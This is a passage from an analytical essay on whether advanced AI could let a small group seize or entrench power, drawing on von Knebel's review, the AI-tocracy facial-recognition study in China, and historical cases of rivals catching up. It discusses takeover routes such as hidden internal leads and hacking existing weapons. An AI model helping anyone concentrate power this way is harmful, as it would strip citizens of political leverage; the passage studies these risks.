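| Armies of citizens | Voting rights often expanded around major wars | Fewer soldiers needed |
| Demand for educated workers | Democratization coincided with industrialization | Fewer skilled workers needed |
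| Better innovation | Studies disagree | AI may innovate equally well under any government |
| Success in war | Democracies have a good record, but may choose easier wars | Soldiers' loyalty and civilian research matter less |
| Better use of information | The Soviet Union struggled to plan centrally | AI may help a central government process information |

Von Knebel concludes that the automation of work and rising inequality threaten democracy most, and that automated armies and cheaper repression add to the threat. Elites would have more to lose from redistribution and less to gain from everyone else's cooperation.

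The review also finds little correlation between an armed citizenry and democracy, which is evidence against Orwell's rule in modern conditions. Libya had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, but rebels needed NATO's air power to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. Defenders of the rule reply that armed citizens only need to make repression difficult, even if they would lose a war.

The argument about armies has a gap, because something that helped to create democracy may not be necessary to keep it. Great powers' armies shrank after 1970, as Onorato and colleagues found, and the United States ended conscription in 1973. Americans did not lose the vote as a result, and many more countries became democracies over the next two decades. This is the closest thing to a direct test of what happens when a democratic state needs fewer soldiers, and the result went against the argument's prediction. But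 these states still needed workers and taxpayers, so it tested the loss of only one kind of dependence.

Oil states come closer to removing the other kind. A government with enough oil money can pay for itself without taxing most of its people. Von Knebel points out that wealth has not made the Gulf monarchies democratic, and cites evidence that democracies with oil-based economies are more likely to revert to authoritarian rule. The Gulf monarchies also provide services to their citizens, so an autocracy with an automated economy might be generous and, for that reason, stable. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that existing institutions can survive a large source of income that doesn't depend on most people's work, at least for half a century.

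Von Knebel acknowledges that democracy is too recent to provide large samples. The paper lists von Knebel's affiliation as the Forethought Foundation, so it adds less independent support to Forethought's work on coups and lock-in than an outside paper would.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

A study of AI already in use avoids much of this extrapolation. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of protests across China with local governments' contracts for facial-recognition systems. They found that local unrest led governments to buy more of the technology, and that those purchases reduced later unrest.

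The economists used the weather to measure the effect of facial recognition on protest, because weather affects whether people go out to protest but does not depend on what the police have bought. Weather that normally favoured protest led to less protest in places that had bought more facial recognition. Comparing places with and without the technology would not have shown this effect, because governments bought it where they expected trouble.

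The firms that won these contracts also went on to develop more products for both governments and private customers. Repression and innovation could therefore reinforce each other, contrary to the usual view that autocracy holds innovation back.

This design is more direct than anything Seshat allows, because it measures a particular AI technology and what followed within years, and compares places under the same national government. But China was an autocracy throughout, so the study is about whether an autocracy persists, not whether power passes to fewer people. Fewer protests also do not necessarily make a regime safer, because rulers can learn from protests about problems before they become dangerous. And police officers still make the arrests when facial recognition is used, so the study cannot show what would happen if machines replaced them.

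### Whether rivals would catch up in time

A lead produces dominance only if its holder can use it before rivals catch up, or if the rivals fail to use what they have copied. The table compares four cases.

| Capability | When rivals had it | Time the leader took to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Horses on the southern Plains | Before the Comanches' expansion | About 30 years |
| Firearms in Hawaii | During the same wars | About 5 years for most of the islands |
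| Atomic bombs | After 4 years | The United States did not try |
| AI models that reason at length | After about 4 months | No developer has dominated the others |

The last row refers to o1, which OpenAI previewed in September 2024, and R1, a model of similar ability that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek let anyone download R1, so the capability spread well beyond one competitor. Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change employers, and von Knebel cites Chinese firms' recruitment of chip engineers from Taiwan and South Korea. This resembles how weapons spread among Seshat's polities, but over months rather than centuries.

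One pair of models cannot establish a general rule, and public releases show only the gap between models that companies choose to release. A developer that used its best system only internally could be further ahead than outsiders knew. This hidden lead is what concerns Davidson and colleagues about exclusive access. Rivals may also find it harder to match the computing power behind a model than to copy its training methods.

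Even an accurate figure for the lag is of little use without knowing how long the leader needs to exploit it. A four-month lead would have been almost useless to Kamehameha, who needed five years to exploit his. If AI made both copying and conquest ten times faster, the leader would be no better placed than before. The leader would gain an advantage only if AI sped up exploiting a lead more than it sped up copying. Robot armies and factories take time to build, which gives rivals a chance to respond. Hacking into existing weapons might take much less time.

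Copying does not guarantee safety either. Kahekili's heirs had guns, foreign allies and rich farmland, but they used these resources against each other the year before Kamehameha landed on Oahu.
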